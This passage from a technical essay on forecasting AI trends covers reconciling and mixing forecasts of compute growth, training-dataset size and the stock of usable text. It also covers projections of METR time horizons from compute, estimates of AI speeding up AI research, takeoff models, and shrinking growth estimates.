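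Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth since 2018 shows the size of the effect. Its three parts multiply to 3.65x a year, and the table gives the 10th to 90th percentile range of that product under different assumptions. The ranges cover only uncertainty about the past growth rates.

| How the errors combine | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the three low ends, then the three high ends | 2.8x to 4.8x | 170x to 2,600x |
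| Independent errors | 3.1x to 4.3x | 280x to 1,500x |
| Correlation of 0.5 between chips and time | 3.0x to 4.5x | 230x to 1,800x |
| Correlation of −0.5 between chips and time | 3.2x to 4.1x | 350x to 1,200x |

Multiplying the ends of the intervals, a common shortcut, gives far too wide a range because it assumes all three rates are too low or too high together. Assuming the rates are independent can make the range too narrow or too wide, depending on the sign of the correlation.

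Reconciliation creates correlations between errors. After the earlier adjustment to match measured compute growth, the errors in chip numbers and training time have a correlation of about −0.5, even if they were independent before it. If chip numbers grew faster than estimated, training time must have grown more slowly to produce the same compute. The adjusted range for compute growth is 3.7x to 4.4x a year. Combining the adjusted intervals for the three parts as if they were independent would give 3.5x to 4.6x, which is about 50% too wide on a log scale.

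### Projecting draws or conditioning on the constraints

A joint distribution avoids these mistakes because it describes all the indicators at once. Forecasters usually represent it with draws, each of which is one simulated future with a value for every indicator. In *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, Girolimetto, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2023) produce draws either by sampling from a joint normal distribution or by resampling past errors. When resampling, taking the errors of all series from the same date keeps the correlations between them.

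The simplest way to make the distribution coherent is to reconcile each draw separately, as *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power* (2018) did with linear constraints. The alternative is to condition the distribution on the constraints, keeping only the futures that satisfy them and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 100%. Both methods give the same answer when the constraints are linear, the errors are normal and W is correct. Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework*, proves that in this case minimum-trace reconciliation also gives the best logarithmic score, which measures how much probability a forecast gave to what happened.

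The methods give different answers at a ceiling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the median forecast for one training run's share of the world's chips is 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in base-10 logarithms. About 16% of draws exceed 100%. Projection moves these to 100% and leaves the median at 50%. Conditioning discards them, and the median falls to 44%. Projection makes sense if the draws represent how many chips a developer would like to use, because a developer that wants more chips than exist will use as many as it can get. Conditioning makes sense if a draw above 100% shows that its assumptions about growth were wrong.

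*Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (Biswas, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) compares conditioning and projection for curved equations. Conditioning forecasts of total compute, for example, means starting from the joint distribution of training and inference, calculating the total each pair implies, and giving more weight to pairs whose total is likely under the separate forecast of the total. An exact calculation is rarely possible, so the paper uses an approximation called an unscented Kalman filter, which passes a few chosen points through the equation (five for two indicators), fits a normal distribution to the results and updates it using the separate forecast. Projection instead requires solving an optimization problem for every draw.

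The tests of both methods used three artificial surfaces and real data from Switzerland and Australia. The Swiss data give yearly rates of immigration and of acquiring citizenship for 26 cantons from 1981 to 2024, and the Australian data give each state's quarterly share of the country's tourism from 1998 to 2017. The table shows the change in CRPS relative to the base forecasts. CRPS measures how far a predicted distribution is from the outcome, so negative numbers are improvements.

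| Method | Swiss immigration | Swiss citizenship | Australian tourism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the linked series from the others | −5% | 0% | +3% |
| Projection, equal weights | +21% | +36% | +9% |
| Projection, variances only | −6% | −1% | +2% |
| Projection, shrunken matrix | −7% | −3% | +2% |
| Conditioning | −9% | −4% | −3% |

Conditioning had the best score on all three real datasets and was much faster, taking 0.06 seconds for the immigration data compared with 5 seconds for projection. But its lead was small. Its score was not significantly different from that of projection with the shrunken matrix for citizenship, or even from that of the base forecasts for tourism. Its advantage also shrank on artificial surfaces with more indicators, and on a bowl-shaped surface with 50 freely varying indicators it did slightly worse than no reconciliation.

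The Swiss test is fairly close to the situation in AI, because each forecast used only 12 years of data. But all the forecasts were for one step ahead, where errors are small and a curved constraint surface is nearly flat over their range. The filter also assumes that errors in the calculated series are independent of errors in the others, which would often be false for AI indicators that analysts estimate from one another. With only a few indicators, a forecaster can avoid both the normal approximation and the independence assumption by simulating many thousands of joint draws and weighting them directly.

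Even when every draw is coherent, the averages across draws may not be. If training and inference add up to the total in every draw, the median total still generally differs from the sum of the two medians. A forecaster who needs one coherent set of figures can report the medians for training and inference, with their sum in place of the median total. Biswas and colleagues suggest choosing the point on the surface with the smallest average squared distance to the draws, measured along the surface.

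## Two projections of training data: averaging and reconciling

Reconciliation treats conflicting forecasts as imperfect estimates of the same value, so the result lies between them. Sometimes, though, it is more likely that one forecast is roughly right and the other is wrong. Researchers had to choose between these two assumptions when they projected how large training datasets would become and when developers would run out of human-written text.

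Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, projected the size of the largest datasets in two ways. The first extends past growth, which ignores limits on compute even though training on more data takes more chips. The second accounts for this by starting from projected compute and calculating the compute-optimal dataset size, which grows with the square root of compute. The table gives the median year, with a 90% interval, in which datasets would reach the estimated stock of each kind of data.

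| Stock | From past dataset growth | From projected compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

High-quality text means sources such as books, news, scientific papers and filtered web pages. Datasets were already close to the limit of this stock, so the two projections reach it at nearly the same date. For the larger stocks of text and images, the projected dates are seven or eight years apart, with the compute-based date later for text but earlier for images.

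Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the study under the same title and concentrated on text. From about 80 language models, they estimated that datasets had grown by 0.38 orders of magnitude, or 2.4x, a year. If compute grows 5x a year, compute-optimal datasets grow by √5, or 2.2x. The two rates give 80-fold and 56-fold growth over five years, so the projections stay close until about 2030. They then diverge because growth slows in the compute forecast by Besiroglu and colleagues.

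### Mixing and reconciling

Villalobos and colleagues combined the projections in an equal mixture, so each value drawn from it has a one-half probability of coming from either projection. The mixture allows either projection to be right, and they had reasons to distrust both. Training data can't keep growing at its past rate for long if compute doesn't keep up, while the compute-based projection depends on a scaling rule, and researchers had already had to replace an earlier rule in 2022.

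For two forecasts with centers μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, gives the mixture's mean and variance:

μ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂

variance = w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₂² + w₁(μ₁ − μ)² + w₂(μ₂ − μ)²

The first half of the variance is the average uncertainty of the two forecasts, and the second half is their disagreement. Reconciling two forecasts of one quantity means requiring them to be equal. If their errors are independent, the formula from the earlier sections reduces to

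μ = (μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

variance = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The statistician Robert Winkler derived the same result in 1981 as a way to combine expert opinions. This variance does not depend on the distance between the forecasts.

As an invented example, suppose two projections of the largest dataset in some future year are 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 in base-10 logarithms.

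| Forecast | Center (trillion tokens) | 90% interval | Chance of 185 to 541 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First projection | 100 | 47 to 213 | 9% |
| Second projection | 1,000 | 469 to 2,130 | 9% |
| Equal mixture | 316 | 55 to 1,800 | 9% |
| Reconciled | 316 | 185 to 541 | 90% |

The mixture and the reconciled forecast have the same center, but in the mixture, which has peaks near 100 and 1,000 trillion, that center is an unlikely outcome. Reconciliation makes it the most likely outcome, with less uncertainty than either original projection had. *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* (2022) shows the same effect with whole numbers. Two counts have expected values of 2 and 4, but a separate forecast puts their total at 9. Reconciling raises the expected values to 2.4 and 4.8, for a total of 7.2, and reduces the variance of both counts.

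The size of the gap between the forecasts helps show which method to use. In the invented example, the gap is 1 in logarithms. If the stated uncertainties were right, its standard deviation would be only 0.28, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 2,500 cases. At least one projection is therefore probably wrong by more than its stated uncertainty, and reconciling the two would hide this. In the earlier breakdown of compute growth, the gap was smaller than one standard error, so a compromise was reasonable.

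Reconciliation is right when both forecasts are noisy measurements of the same thing. For example, OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 has been estimated both from its power capacity and from its spending. If the forecasts instead follow from rival assumptions, and at most one set of assumptions will hold, a mixture is right. The two data projections are closer to this case because they disagree about whether dataset growth will slow when compute growth does.

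The weights also have a different meaning in a mixture, where they are the probabilities that each projection is right. A forecaster can update these probabilities as data arrive, but the two data projections hardly differ before 2030, so observations up to then will provide little evidence about which is better. Equal weights are therefore a sensible choice.

Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives a further argument for mixing. Under a family of scores that includes squared error and CRPS, a mixture scores better than its components do on average, by an amount equal to their disagreement. It can still score worse than the better component. Krüger also proves that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is underconfident: its intervals are too wide. This matters less for AI trends, because their published intervals are often too narrow.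 *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) develops ways to correct the width, but they require a long record of past forecasts, and the AI series are short.

A third option is to simulate both projections and take the smaller value in each simulated future. This would be right if compute strictly limited dataset size, but it is too strict here because developers can train a smaller model on more data with the same compute.

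### The stock of usable text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the public web, starting with the size of Google's index. If a word appears on 1% of a sample of web pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. They did this calculation for 100 words of varying frequency and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has about 75 billion unique addresses.

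They then converted pages into tokens, allowed for text too poor to train on, and scaled up what was left because models can train on the same text several times with little loss. The resulting effective stock was about 300 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The 2022 estimate for high-quality text was only about 10 trillion tokens. It assumed that half of a good dataset had to come from curated sources such as books and papers. Later research found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated text, which raised the estimate about fivefold, and allowing for repetition raised it another two to five times. A stock 30 times larger delayed the date when datasets were expected to use it up only from 2024 to 2028, because datasets growing 2.4x a year become 30 times larger in 3.9 years.

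Private text would delay the limit by even less. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on closed platforms by dividing each platform's text by its share of web traffic. Their estimates ranged from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook. Including closed platforms and instant messages might bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the limit by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers could use much of this text, for legal reasons and because competing companies hold it.

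### When datasets reach the stock

In the median projection, training datasets become as large as the stock of text in 2028 (80% interval 2026 to 2032), when the stock is about 400 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal model trained on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 100 times Grok 4's training compute.

Meta trained Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. If datasets grow 2.4x a year from there, they reach 400 trillion tokens in January 2028, which is nearly the same date. They reach 100 trillion in mid-2026 and 1,000 trillion in early 2029, so uncertainty about the stock accounts for less than half of the published range. The later dates in that range require datasets to grow more slowly. The two projections agree about the years around the median, so mixing them rather than reconciling them matters mainly for the later dates.

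The forecast also assumes that developers train compute-optimally, but many overtrain their models, using more tokens per parameter than is optimal. Villalobos and colleagues modelled this as a choice of parameters N, training tokens D and price per token P that maximizes profit:

maximize I(P − 2N) − 6ND, subject to 6ND + 2NI = C₀

Here I is the number of tokens sold and C₀ is the total compute budget. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Sales rise with the quality of the model and fall with the price. If a 1% price increase reduces sales by 1.1%, the most profitable model is close to compute-optimal. If it reduces sales by 2%, the most profitable model is overtrained about fivefold. If customers are more sensitive to both price and quality, overtraining can reach 100-fold.

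With compute held fixed, fivefold overtraining multiplies the dataset by √5, or 2.2. That is about one year of growth, so datasets match the stock in size in 2027. 100-fold overtraining multiplies the dataset by 10 and moves the date to 2025.

Developers could keep improving models after the text runs out by holding the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and adding parameters. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could eventually be worth as much as a 100-fold increase in compute-optimal training, although it would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. A limit on text therefore makes additional compute less useful, but it doesn't cap projected compute.

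### The forecasts against actual datasets

Epoch AI lists the dataset sizes of notable models up to August 2025. The last column of the table applies the square-root rule to each model's training compute.

| Model | Released | Dataset (trillions) | Compute-optimal size (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | 11 |
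| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 30 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 4.0 |

The 2022 forecast was right about dataset sizes but wrong about the limit on them. It projected that datasets would use up the high-quality text in 2024, and Llama 3's training dataset exceeded the estimated stock that April. A year later, Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on more than three times that estimate.

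The 2024 forecast was accurate in its first year, as the largest dataset grew 2.4x from Llama 3 to Qwen3, exactly the projected rate. The compute-based projection looks equally accurate, since the compute-optimal dataset for Grok 4, from July 2025, is 41 trillion tokens. The agreement is partly luck, however, because Qwen3 used only about 1% of Grok 4's compute and its dataset was nine times the compute-optimal size. The figures for past dataset growth come from models whose developers publish their dataset sizes, whereas the compute-based projection describes the largest runs, whose datasets are mostly secret.

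Behemoth was the largest of these models by compute, and its dataset implies about fivefold overtraining. If that is typical of the largest runs, 2027 is a better estimate than 2028.

There is less evidence for 2026. Extending the 2.4x trend gives about 120 trillion tokens for September 2026. The compute-optimal dataset for GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run, is 56 trillion tokens, so Astra would be on trend if OpenAI overtrained it fivefold. It may well have used less text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in the growth of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large general dataset. It attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

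Language datasets in Epoch AI's list grow by 3.7x a year, well above 2.4x. The faster rate is probably a poor guide to the future, since the list begins in 2010 with very small datasets. Projecting from Qwen3 at 3.7x a year would bring the 2028 date forward by only about a year.

### What dataset size counts

Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's figures, defines dataset size as the number of unique data points. It gives the unit for language as tokens in one place and words in another, but the two differ by only about 25%. Repetition is a bigger problem, because the stock of 300 trillion tokens allows for using the same text two to five times and so contains only 60 trillion to 150 trillion unique tokens. On the 2.4x trend, a series that counts unique text would reach that limit between late 2025 and the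 end of 2026 and level off there, without ever reaching 300 trillion.

Counting images and video as training data requires converting them into tokens. Behemoth is a multimodal model, so its 30 trillion tokens include data other than text. Villalobos and colleagues count an image as 30 tokens, a midpoint between one estimate of about three and the hundreds that image software often uses. A tenfold error in either direction would shift the date when such data run out by more than two years. Epoch AI suggests in *AI in 2030* that multimodal data might increase the public stock tenfold or more, enough for datasets to keep growing until 2030 if models learn as much from it as from text.

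Text generated by models changes the measure most. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is 37 trillion a year, about the size of Qwen3's training dataset. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from its successful attempts, so it can generate nearly all of its own training text, as DeepSeek's R1 did. The human-made text used in such training could grow very slowly while compute continues on trend. Some of that compute goes into producing and checking the generated text, so a forecaster who converts all of it into training tokens will overestimate their number.

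The largest dataset in Epoch AI's list is 150 trillion tokens, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model released the same day is listed at 23 trillion. Dividing the larger model's training compute by 6 times its 5.1 billion active parameters gives 160 trillion, so Epoch AI probably inferred the 150 trillion figure from compute. If so, the figure may include generated and repeated text, and it isn't independent evidence for the compute-based projection.

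A forecaster should therefore project unique human-made text separately from tokens processed in training. The stock limits only the amount of unique text, and the compute equation uses only the number of tokens processed. Training runs could process the forecast 400 trillion tokens in 2028 while using far less than all the public text.

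## Projecting capability from projected compute

Forecasters can derive capability from projected compute, much as Villalobos and colleagues derived dataset size from it. Such a conditional projection fixes a path for one indicator and uses a model to derive the others. It suits questions such as how long a fall in spending would delay a given level of capability. Unlike reconciliation, it does not adjust the fixed path, even when the derived figures look odd. Its prediction intervals also exclude the possibility that compute follows a different path.

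Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive METR's time horizon from compute. They conclude that the log growth rates of the two are proportional, so halving the rate for compute would halve the rate for the time horizon.

### From compute to time horizon

The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A:

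Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Let g( ) stand for a log growth rate, and let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

g(Y) = γ × [g(A) + g(C)]

Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3.5x, so effective compute grows 14x. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45. Since 14 to the power 0.45 is 3.3, the horizon grows 3.3x a year, or doubles every seven months. This matches METR's original trend for 2019 to 2025, but the match isn't evidence for the model, because the 3.5x comes from solving this same equation for g(A). The 95% interval for that 3.5x estimate runs from 1.9x to 37x a year.

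The second equation is a standard one in the economics of growth:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, which developers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ measures how much additional compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that g(A) is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which requires

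g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

If algorithms improve more slowly than this, the fraction rises and research speeds up until it reaches the steady rate. When λ is 1, a small deviation halves in about the time that experimental compute takes to double, which is five months if compute grows 5x a year. Whitfill and colleagues therefore ignore the adjustment period.

They next assume that training and experimental compute both grow as fast as their total, R. Combining the equations gives

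g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

Nothing so far prevents γ from changing as compute grows. But if the horizon and R have both grown at constant rates, and λ/β is fixed, then γ must have been constant too. F has therefore been a power law, and the forecast assumes that it remains one.

The historical data cover OpenAI from 2018 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues built the compute series from tax filings and Epoch AI's spending estimates, then converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how well it used them. The horizon and R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate. Calculating the ratio of the two growth rates from separately estimated parts gives a similar result, with γ × (1 + λ/β) at about 0.89 when λ/β is set to an earlier estimate of 0.95.

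However, if two quantities each grow at a constant rate, the ratio of their growth rates is constant whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's headcount would also have fitted the horizon if it had grown steadily. The two trends therefore can't test the claim that slower compute growth would slow the horizon's growth, which depends on the equations. The horizon also may not have grown at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in time horizon to October 2024.

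The assumption that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate also matters more than Whitfill and colleagues suggest. They show that the formula still holds with different growth rates if experiments' share of R&D compute is about λ/β times training's share, which they consider plausible. But elsewhere they put training's share at a tenth, which makes experiments' share 0.9, far above the 0.095 that this condition requires. If training compute grew 5x a year and experimental compute only 2.6x, the formula would understate growth in the horizon by about a fifth.

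### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Models from one family share their algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. If γ is constant, log time horizon should rise linearly with log compute, with the same slope in every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also measured the horizon directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

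Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to 30 points, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after the constants (an R² of 0.906). But the trend levelled off for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the larger models had fewer tokens per parameter. When they replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same training loss, the R² rose to 0.949. A curve whose slope declines with compute fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972.

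They call the results broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive. The test uses only two model families, and its 30 data points are not independent because each model appears on several benchmarks. A high R² is also easy to get when both quantities rise with model size. More importantly, the test covers only the first equation. In the theoretical model, a compute slowdown has its full effect only if experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve. Llama and Qwen provide no evidence that it does, because algorithms don't change within a family.

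### What slower compute does to the forecast

The forecast needs only the ratio of past growth rates:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The ratio has to be applied to the same compute series it was estimated from. It is about 1 for OpenAI's R&D compute. Applying that ratio to the compute of the largest training runs, which grows 5x a year, would give 5x annual growth in the time horizon, well above the 3.3x that METR observed.

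The table applies the rule to the running example, using the compute of the largest training runs as a proxy for all R&D compute. In the second row, the compute of these runs grows only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips. In the last row, spending stops growing, and compute rises only because chips give more performance per dollar.

| Path of compute | Compute growth per year | Horizon doubles every | Horizon growth over five years |
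|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 5x | 7 months | 380x |
| Grows with the chip stock | 2.6x | 12 months | 34x |
| Spending stays flat | 1.49x | 28 months | 4x |

The lower rows are slightly too pessimistic because they assume that algorithmic progress slows immediately. That adjustment takes longer when compute grows slowly, and could take a year or more if spending is flat.

Measurement error also matters more in a slowdown. METR (2026) puts the historical uncertainty in a model's time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models that complete nearly all of METR's tasks. A twofold error shifts the projected date of a milestone by one doubling time, which is 7 months on trend but 28 months with flat spending.

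Whitfill and colleagues based their main projection on OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that computation per dollar improves as it did from 2018 to 2025. In this projection, compute stays near its trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as it would on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

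The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone is further away, so more of the growth towards it happens after the slowdown. If growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone that was due two years later takes six years instead, a delay of four years. One that was due three and a half years later takes ten and a half, a delay of seven.

The projected delay also depends on the shape of F. With the declining slope from the Llama and Qwen data, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main delays as a lower bound if returns to compute are falling. However, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. If so, the horizon would have to rise faster than exponentially at some point, which would shorten the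 delays.

### When AI does some of the research

The main objection to proportionality is that AI can do the research that improves it. Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of the second equation, which rules out a software-only singularity (self-sustaining acceleration from better software, without more compute). They say their model is accurate only if compute is the bottleneck, or only until such a singularity begins.

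In an appendix they add research labour L, with weight α:

g(A) = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × g(E) + α × g(L)]

If α is 0.67 and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year, halving compute growth lowers growth in the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But this estimate treats labour as staff, whose growth doesn't depend on what AI can do.

A small extension shows what happens when it does. Suppose AI multiplies the output of each researcher by a power φ of effective compute, so that L = staff × (A × C)^φ. Substituting this into the equation and solving gives

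growth of effective compute = growth without AI's help / (1 − κφ)

where κ = αλ/β, or about 0.64. If κφ is 0.5, progress is twice as fast. If it reaches 1, no steady growth rate exists and progress keeps accelerating. With κ at 0.64, this happens when a tenfold rise in effective compute makes researchers about 37 times as productive. Doubled progress requires about a sixfold gain.

Below that threshold, the speedup from AI's help multiplies all growth by the same factor. The past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth is therefore too low to use for projections, but halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%. Above the threshold, the past ratio is no guide to future growth. Treating φ as constant is a simplification, because the gain could jump once AI can do the last tasks that hold researchers up.

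The best evidence on the size of the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI.

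*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR adds that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

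If METR is right, extending the old relation between Anthropic's training compute and its capability would have projected only about half of last year's gain. That doesn't yet refute proportionality, because R in the model includes experimental compute, and METR ruled out only training compute as the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

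Suppose software progress has to triple for capability to advance twice as fast. If R&D compute stays on its old path, effective labour must rise more than sevenfold. If compute rises in step with labour, tripling both is enough, and compute accounts for 45% of the speedup. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Attributing 45% of that 80% to compute would reduce AI's share to 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

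Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a larger figure for labour. Cotra reasons that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, because training compute did not accelerate. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up, so Cotra's estimate for today is about tenfold. A single tenfold gain would not sustain the faster pace as the easy ideas run out. Researchers' productivity has to keep rising, which is why φ in the equation above links it to growing effective compute.

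The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. Such informal self-reports are weak support for the tenfold estimate, since people may misjudge their own productivity.

More objective measures give lower figures, though they cover earlier tools. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. METR (2026) found in an early 2025 experiment that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used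 AI. It considers a speedup likely by early 2026, but calls its newer data very weak evidence of the speedup's size, partly because lower pay changed which developers took part.

METR also saw no sign that a shortage of experimental compute, training compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. If the finding is correct, the assumption that compute alone limits algorithmic progress already fits Anthropic poorly. However, progress could come to depend on compute again, because faster researchers need more experiments.

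### Models that generate every series

A forecaster can simulate the feedback loop between compute and capability instead of fixing compute first and deriving capability from it. In this loop, capability determines how much research AI can automate, automation changes the speed of research, and faster research raises effective compute and therefore capability. These quantities are then consistent with one another at every date in each simulated future, so the forecaster doesn't need to reconcile them afterwards.

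Epoch AI's GATE is one such model. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes it, GATE divides software and hardware research into many tasks and assumes how much more effective compute is needed to automate all of them than to automate 20%. The share of tasks that AI performs, the compute for experiments and the compute for running the AI together determine how much research gets done. An equation like the one for A above then gives the resulting gain in software efficiency. GATE also models the wider economy, so spending on compute can respond to the output that automation creates, whereas Whitfill and colleagues have to base their spending figures on OpenAI's plans.

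Models such as GATE rely on an estimate of how much effective compute full automation requires, which nobody has measured. GATE bases its estimate on comparisons with the human brain and, with median settings, predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model with a similar design, originally predicted 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

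The AI Futures Model, which the AI 2027 team released in December 2025, extrapolates METR's time horizon instead of comparing AI with the brain. The modellers guess the horizon at which AI could replace a project's entire coding staff, then calculate the effective compute needed to reach it. Until then, the horizon grows more slowly as growth in compute and labour slows, but automated research speeds it up. The model then tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI can replace all human researchers.

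What follows depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. This condition is a more detailed version of the threshold at κφ = 1. In some simulations, superintelligence arrives within months of full research automation. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more compute.

The model still leaves out important links, including the automation of chip design, chip production and the general economy. It also has no equation for data, because the modellers implicitly assume that data improves in proportion to algorithms. A shortage of human-written text would therefore not affect its projections. Only some of its parameters come from measurements, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

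The choice of equations can matter more than the data. The new model's median date for full coding automation was three to five years later than its predecessor's, mainly because the modellers changed how they represented automated research, and less because of new evidence. Running thousands of simulations with different parameters does not capture this uncertainty, since they all use the same equations. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085. Those forecasts predate METR's assessment, which Cotra thinks points to much earlier dates than the AI 2027 team had projected.

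A smaller model makes the guesses easier to examine. In a February 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa reduces the AI Futures Model to eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Even eight parameters are a lot to estimate from a few years of data, particularly when some describe levels of automation that no company has reached.

Forecasters can also run any of these models on a fixed compute path, with and without automated research. They can use either run to answer the question Whitfill and colleagues asked. The difference between the two runs shows how much of the projected capability depends on AI speeding up its own development.

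## Shrinking growth rates toward no change

Reconciliation makes conflicting growth rates consistent, but consistent rates can still all be too high. Shrinkage can correct for this by moving each estimate toward no change. This deliberately introduces bias, but it reduces total error if random error falls by more than the bias adds.

### When a biased estimate is more accurate

Suppose the true log growth rate is μ and a forecaster has an unbiased estimate of it with standard error s. Multiplying the estimate by a weight w between 0 and 1 gives

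expected squared error = w²s² + (1 − w)²μ²

The first term is random error and the second is bias. Lowering w slightly from 1 cuts the first term by more than it adds to the second, so a little shrinkage always helps, but too much increases the error. For example, halving an estimate reduces the expected error only if the true rate is less than 1.7 standard errors from zero, and the forecaster doesn't know the true rate.

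With three or more estimates, the data can show how far to shrink them. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) reviews James and Stein's 1961 rule, which has a lower expected total squared error than the original estimates whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris (1977) explain the rule using the batting averages of 18 baseball players early in a season. The player with the highest average is probably good but has probably also been lucky. Moving all 18 averages toward the group's mean therefore predicts the rest of the season better in total, though it worsens the predictions for some players.

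For k independent estimates and a target of zero, the James-Stein weight is

w = 1 − (k − 2) / (sum of squared ratios of estimate to standard error)

In Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth, the rates for chip speed, number of chips and training time are about 11, 6 and 5 standard errors above zero. This makes the weight 0.994, so the rule lowers the three log growth rates by only 0.6%. Measurement noise is therefore a weak reason to shrink these trends, and a better one is that growth may slow, which the standard errors don't account for.

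### Three targets

Shrinkage can use any target:

shrunken rate = w × estimated rate + (1 − w) × target rate

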